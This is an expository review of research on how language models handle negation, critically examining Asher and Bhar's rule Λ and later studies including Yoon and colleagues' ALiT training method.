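Λ takes its positive probabilities from μ, which is unfit according to Proposition 1. Suppose a model completes "Lassie is a" with "collie" (.5) or "dog" (.3). These are reasonable forecasts of the next word, but Λ turns them into a probability of .7 that Lassie is not a dog. Every collie is a dog, so by the third constraint "dog" should be at least as probable as "collie". The model's values violate this constraint, but the constraint doesn't determine whether to raise the probability of "dog" or lower that of "collie".

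Whole sentences are even harder to handle with this rule. If "It is raining" has a probability of .01 as a string, Λ gives "It is not raining" a probability of .99, whether or not it is raining. Nearly every sentence is improbable as a string, so a model that applied the rule to all of them would give a high probability to the negation of nearly every sentence.

Asher and Bhar can answer that they apply Λ to narrow tasks, some of which have mutually exclusive answers. France has only one capital, and a context either entails a hypothesis or doesn't. A coherent reasoner would also give such answers probabilities that sum to 1. In the fill-in-the-blank test, the output depends only on how the five candidates rank, not on their exact probabilities. This is a good defence of those uses, but it doesn't cover the Lassie or weather cases.

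They can also argue that positive sentences are the best place to start because training text contains so many of them. In an appendix they assume that the model completes positive sentences correctly. If it doesn't, Λ carries the error over to the negated sentence. A model that gave Marseille .8 and Paris .05 would give a probability of .95 to the capital of France not being Paris. But this would be an ordinary hallucination rather than a strong one, because France could have had a different capital.

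## Did the method work, and do newer models still fail?

Λ stopped models from giving the same answer to a sentence and its negation, as Asher and Bhar intended. It is less clear whether it made the answers more accurate. They tried Λ on BERT, RoBERTa and Llama-2 7B, which are now mostly of historical interest. But on a test from October 2026, much newer models still made the same mistake in about half of cases.

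### Yes/no questions

The simplest experiment used contexts such as "There was a red car" and "There was no red car", each with the question "Was there a red car?". Five templates and six colours gave 30 affirmative and 30 negated contexts. After training on ordinary question answering, the large versions of BERT and RoBERTa answered every question correctly without Λ, so Λ could not improve their scores.

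An earlier version of the paper also gives scores for the small versions:

| Model | Positive contexts | Negated contexts | Negated contexts with Λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (small) | 53% | 100% | 53% |
| BERT (small) | 57% | 100% | 57% |

The small models answered "no" too often. In these templates "no" is always the right answer after a negated context and never after a positive one, which explains the 100%. Λ ignores the model's own answer for the negated context and uses the opposite of its answer for the positive one. If a model is given "There was a red car" and answers that there wasn't one, then with Λ it will answer that there was one when given "There was no red car", so its two answers will be consistent but both wrong.

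Asher and Bhar write that Λ "yielded the best results for the small models", which is true of the models' consistency but not their accuracy. The templates are also too easy to test Λ properly, because a model that answered "yes" to every positive context without reading it would score 100% on both kinds.

### Filling in the blanks

For the fill-in-the-blank test, Asher and Bhar took 51 prompts from Kassner and Schütze and 2,926 from a larger set by Jang, Mtumbuka and Lukasiewicz. They counted how often a model completed a sentence and its negation with the same word. RoBERTa's large version did so for 32 of the 51 prompts and 1,038 of the 2,926, and BERT's small version for 26 and 936. With Λ, neither model repeated a word this way on any prompt. On the larger set, 6 of RoBERTa's new completions and 162 of BERT's made no sense.

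The zeros were guaranteed, because Λ always answers with the model's fifth choice, which can't be the same word as its first. Always taking the second choice would also have scored zero, as would always answering with the same unrelated word. A new sentence counts as a success whether or not it is true, so "Warsaw is not the most diverse place in Poland" counts as one.

A repeated word doesn't show that the negated sentence is false, either. BERT filled in "museum" for both the positive and the negated sentence about the Teatr Wielki, which is an opera house, so only the negated sentence is true. One of the failures printed for RoBERTa contains no negation. Both prompts read "Isaac's chains made out of ...", and RoBERTa answered "wood" both times. This may be a misprint, but if RoBERTa was given the same prompt twice, it was right to repeat its answer, and Λ introduced a conflict by changing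 one answer to "glass".

### Entailment with negated sentences

Natural language inference is a better test because the labels that Λ produces can be wrong. Asher and Bhar used two datasets: RTE, which has the labels "entailment" and "not entailment", and SNLI, which splits "not entailment" into "contradiction" and "neutral". Hossain and colleagues had added negations to both by hand in 2020 but had not kept the positive pairs that Λ needs, so Asher and Bhar reconstructed 212 positive pairs for RTE and completed 117 examples for SNLI.

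They also corrected some of the labels. The negated SNLI labeled "A woman with tattoos does not chain her bike to a post" a contradiction of the context about the tattooed cyclist. But both could be true if a second tattooed woman didn't chain her bike, so they changed the hypothesis to begin "No woman with tattoos".

A context C and a hypothesis h make four combinations. In this invented example, C is "The dog is barking" and h is "The dog is making a noise".

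| Context | Hypothesis | Does it follow? | How Λ decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barking | Making a noise | Yes | Asks the model |
| Barking | Not making a noise | No | If C entails h, it can't entail ¬h |
| Not barking | Not making a noise | No | ¬C entails ¬h only if h entails C |
| Not barking | Making a noise | No | If ¬C entails ¬h, it can't entail h |

The third rule is contraposition. A noisy dog may be howling rather than barking, so h doesn't entail C. For the same reason, a dog that isn't barking may still be noisy. To apply the rule, Λ gives the model the positive pair in reverse order, with h as the context.

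Asher and Bhar derive the rule for C and ¬h from an equation:

μ(E | C, ¬h) = 1 − μ(E | C, h)

where E is the label "entailment". This equation is wrong whenever the context leaves the hypothesis open. "The dog is barking" entails neither "The dog is hungry" nor "The dog is not hungry", so both probabilities should be 0. The rules they actually use avoid the mistake by applying the equation in one direction only: if C entails h, then C doesn't entail ¬h. If C doesn't entail h, it might contradict h or leave it open, and two labels can't distinguish these cases.

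As a result, the two-label rules never output "entailment" for C and ¬h, as Asher and Bhar acknowledge. Λ scores .89 on this combination, the same as answering "not entailment" every time. The three-label rules don't have this problem, because if C contradicts h, it entails ¬h.

The method also has to account for the scope of negation. "A man with blue shoes was not sleeping" denies that the man was sleeping, but not that he had blue shoes, so "A man had shoes" still follows. Asher and Bhar marked by hand which part of each context the negation applied to, and their rules allow a hypothesis to follow from the rest. Given the correct labels for the positive sentences, the rules scored .94 on negated RTE, but only .85 when they treated the whole context as negated.

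The scores of .94 on RTE and .96 on SNLI are ceilings, since they show how well the rules do when the model makes no mistakes. Llama 2 made plenty, even on positive sentences:

| Test set and method | C, ¬h | ¬C, h | ¬C, ¬h | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE, Llama 2 alone | .76 | .63 | .70 | .71 |
| RTE, Llama 2 with Λ | .89 | .76 | .80 | .80 |
| RTE, Λ with correct labels | .89 | .96 | .98 | .94 |
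| SNLI, Llama 2 alone | .71 | .12 | .11 | .43 |
| SNLI, Llama 2 with Λ | .77 | .67 | .67 | .72 |
| SNLI, Λ with correct labels | .96 | .97 | .95 | .96 |

The overall scores for Llama 2 match the averages only if the positive pairs, on which Λ changes nothing, are included. On the negated combinations alone, Λ raised the average from about .70 to .82 on RTE and from .31 to .70 on SNLI. With a fine-tuned Llama 2, the overall score rose from .46 to .73.

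The improvement on RTE is less impressive than it looks. For ¬C and h, the rules that ignore scope always output "not entailment", and they also score .76. So on two of the three negated combinations, Llama 2 with Λ did no better than always answering "not entailment", and Llama 2 alone did worse.

The improvement on SNLI is much larger, but it starts from scores of .12 and .11, well below the .33 or so expected from random guessing among three labels. Llama 2 must have been making some systematic mistake when the context was negated, and almost any sensible rule would have helped. Λ also had the advantage of using the hand-marked scope, which Llama 2 alone did not have. Still, the experiment shows that a weak model can do better if it judges only positive sentences and rules handle the negation.

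In their introduction, Asher and Bhar report gains of 13% on one dataset and 91% on the other. The 13% is the relative improvement from .71 to .80. The same calculation gives 67% for the improvement from .43 to .72 and 59% for the improvement from .46 to .73. No pair of overall scores in the tables gives 91%.

Asher and Bhar acknowledge most of the other limitations. Λ handles a single logical operator, someone has to mark the scope, and they haven't studied negation in longer generated text in any depth. Fine-tuning made Llama 2 very good at judging C and h, but the model remained weaker on the reversed pairs and on the parts of contexts outside the negation, which the rules also depend on. They planned to extend Λ to multi-step reasoning, train models to find the scope themselves, and switch to Llama 3.

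### Larger models and more languages

Newer work suggests that larger models have less trouble with negated hypotheses. *Towards the Roots of the Negation Problem* (Vrabcová, Kadlčík and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open models with 1.5 to 123 billion parameters. One of its datasets, NoSNLI-ML, has 6,261 contexts from SNLI, each with a hypothesis and its negation, in English, Czech, German and Ukrainian. The models had to answer "True" or "False" without reasoning first. The gap in accuracy between negated and other hypotheses was generally smaller for larger models, although a mid-sized Mistral model did markedly worse than this trend predicts.

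Vrabcová and colleagues left out neutral pairs, so exactly one of the two hypotheses should follow from each context. Asher and Bhar's equation is correct only in this case. On such a dataset, Λ would make the model exactly as accurate on the negated hypotheses as on the others.

Translating negation may be easier still, since a translator only has to carry "not" over into the new sentence, without working out what it excludes. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026), six open models translated negation robustly between languages. The models also seem to share a representation of negation across languages, since a direction in the internal state extracted from one language could add or remove negation in another.

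Small models do badly at judging whether negated statements are true. In *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models*, Seo, Moon and Lim inserted "not" into 1,950 statements, reversing whether each was true. Llama-3-8B's accuracy on statements from dialogues fell from 78% to 45%. Step-by-step reasoning didn't consistently help. With two examples in the prompt, the same model scored 51% on negated statements from three tasks whether or not it reasoned first.

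Seo, Moon and Lim cite Asher and Bhar's explanation for this, but some of their examples allow another explanation. In one, the question is which male actor starred in *The Messenger*, and the negated answer is that the film did not star Michael Sheen. This statement is true, and the correct label is "not hallucinated", but it doesn't answer the question, so a model might reject it for that reason.

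### The same answer with and without "not"

Yoon and colleagues ran a much larger version of the fill-in-the-blank test. They took questions from six benchmarks, covering facts, logical reasoning and images, and added "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" to make 105,048 pairs. They kept about half of these for the final test and counted only questions the model had answered correctly without the negation. This avoids the Teatr Wielki problem, because repeating a correct answer when the question is negated is normally a mistake.

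OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna changed its answer in 48% of cases and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 in 60%. The six open models ranged from 29% for Llama 3.1-8B to 63% for the largest Gemma 3. About 95% of the two commercial models' new answers were of the right kind, such as another city in place of Madrid. Yoon and colleagues did not check whether the new answers were true.

The prompts most like Asher and Bhar's are unfinished sentences such as "The occupation of Enrico Chiesa is not". On these, GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its answer in 56% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 49%. RoBERTa repeated its answer on 35% of the larger set in 2024, but that figure includes prompts it got wrong in the first place, so the comparison doesn't show that models have become worse.

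One objection is that hardly anyone asks "What is not the capital of Spain?", so a model that answers "Madrid" may have treated "not" as a typing error, as a helpful person might. Yoon and colleagues chose to keep unusual questions as long as they were grammatical and clear. The objection is weaker for unfinished sentences, where repeating the answer produces a plainly false statement.

It is also unclear how far the results apply to the best models. Yoon and colleagues don't say whether the commercial models could reason before answering, which would give them a chance to notice the "not". OpenAI and Anthropic have stronger models than the two in the test.

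### Training a model to change its answer

Yoon and colleagues designed a training method, Adaptive Logit Inversion Training (ALiT), to counter the models' tendency to repeat confident answers. It requires a larger correction when the original answer is more confident. They had measured the tendency only in the six open models, where its strength varied.

ALiT starts from the model's raw scores for the next word. Suppose that for "What is the capital of Spain?" the model gives "Madrid" a score of 10 and "Paris" 6, and that "not" changes these to 8 and 7. The negation has moved both scores in the right direction, but not far enough. ALiT exaggerates the change:

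target score = original score + β × (negated score − original score)

The method chooses the smallest β, starting from 1, that puts some other word as far ahead of "Madrid" as "Madrid" originally was ahead of the next-highest word. "Madrid" originally led "Paris" by 4 points, and each unit of β moves "Paris" 3 points closer, so reversing the lead takes β = 8/3. The target scores are then about 4.7 for "Madrid" and 8.7 for "Paris". A larger original lead would have required a larger β. Training moves the model toward these targets and penalizes changes to its answers to the original questions.

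Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3-12B in this way on one benchmark of factual questions. On new questions from that benchmark, the rate at which it changed its answer rose from 58% to 97%. They compared ALiT with three standard training methods on the other five benchmarks:

| Training | Changed its answer | New answer of the right kind | Variety of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 97% | 80% |
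| ALiT | 85% | 98% | 76% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 87% | 99% | 39% |
| Unlikelihood training | 89% | 58% | 84% |
| Direct preference optimization | 99% | 53% | 84% |

Variety here is the share of answers other than the most common one. Unlikelihood training only makes the original answer less probable, which leads to the eggplant problem, where the model avoids "Madrid" but often doesn't name a city. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model a specific alternative for each question, and the model learned to reuse a few answers. When the original answer was also the model's usual choice under negation, fine-tuning lowered the rate of change from 34% to 19%. ALiT raised it to 40%, which still leaves most of these cases wrong.

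ALiT barely affected the model's other abilities, with its average on four general benchmarks falling from 78.0% to 77.7%. Unlike Λ, ALiT needs negated prompts for training, but Yoon and colleagues generated them automatically from ordinary questions. They took the targets from the model's own scores, so nobody had to write the answers.
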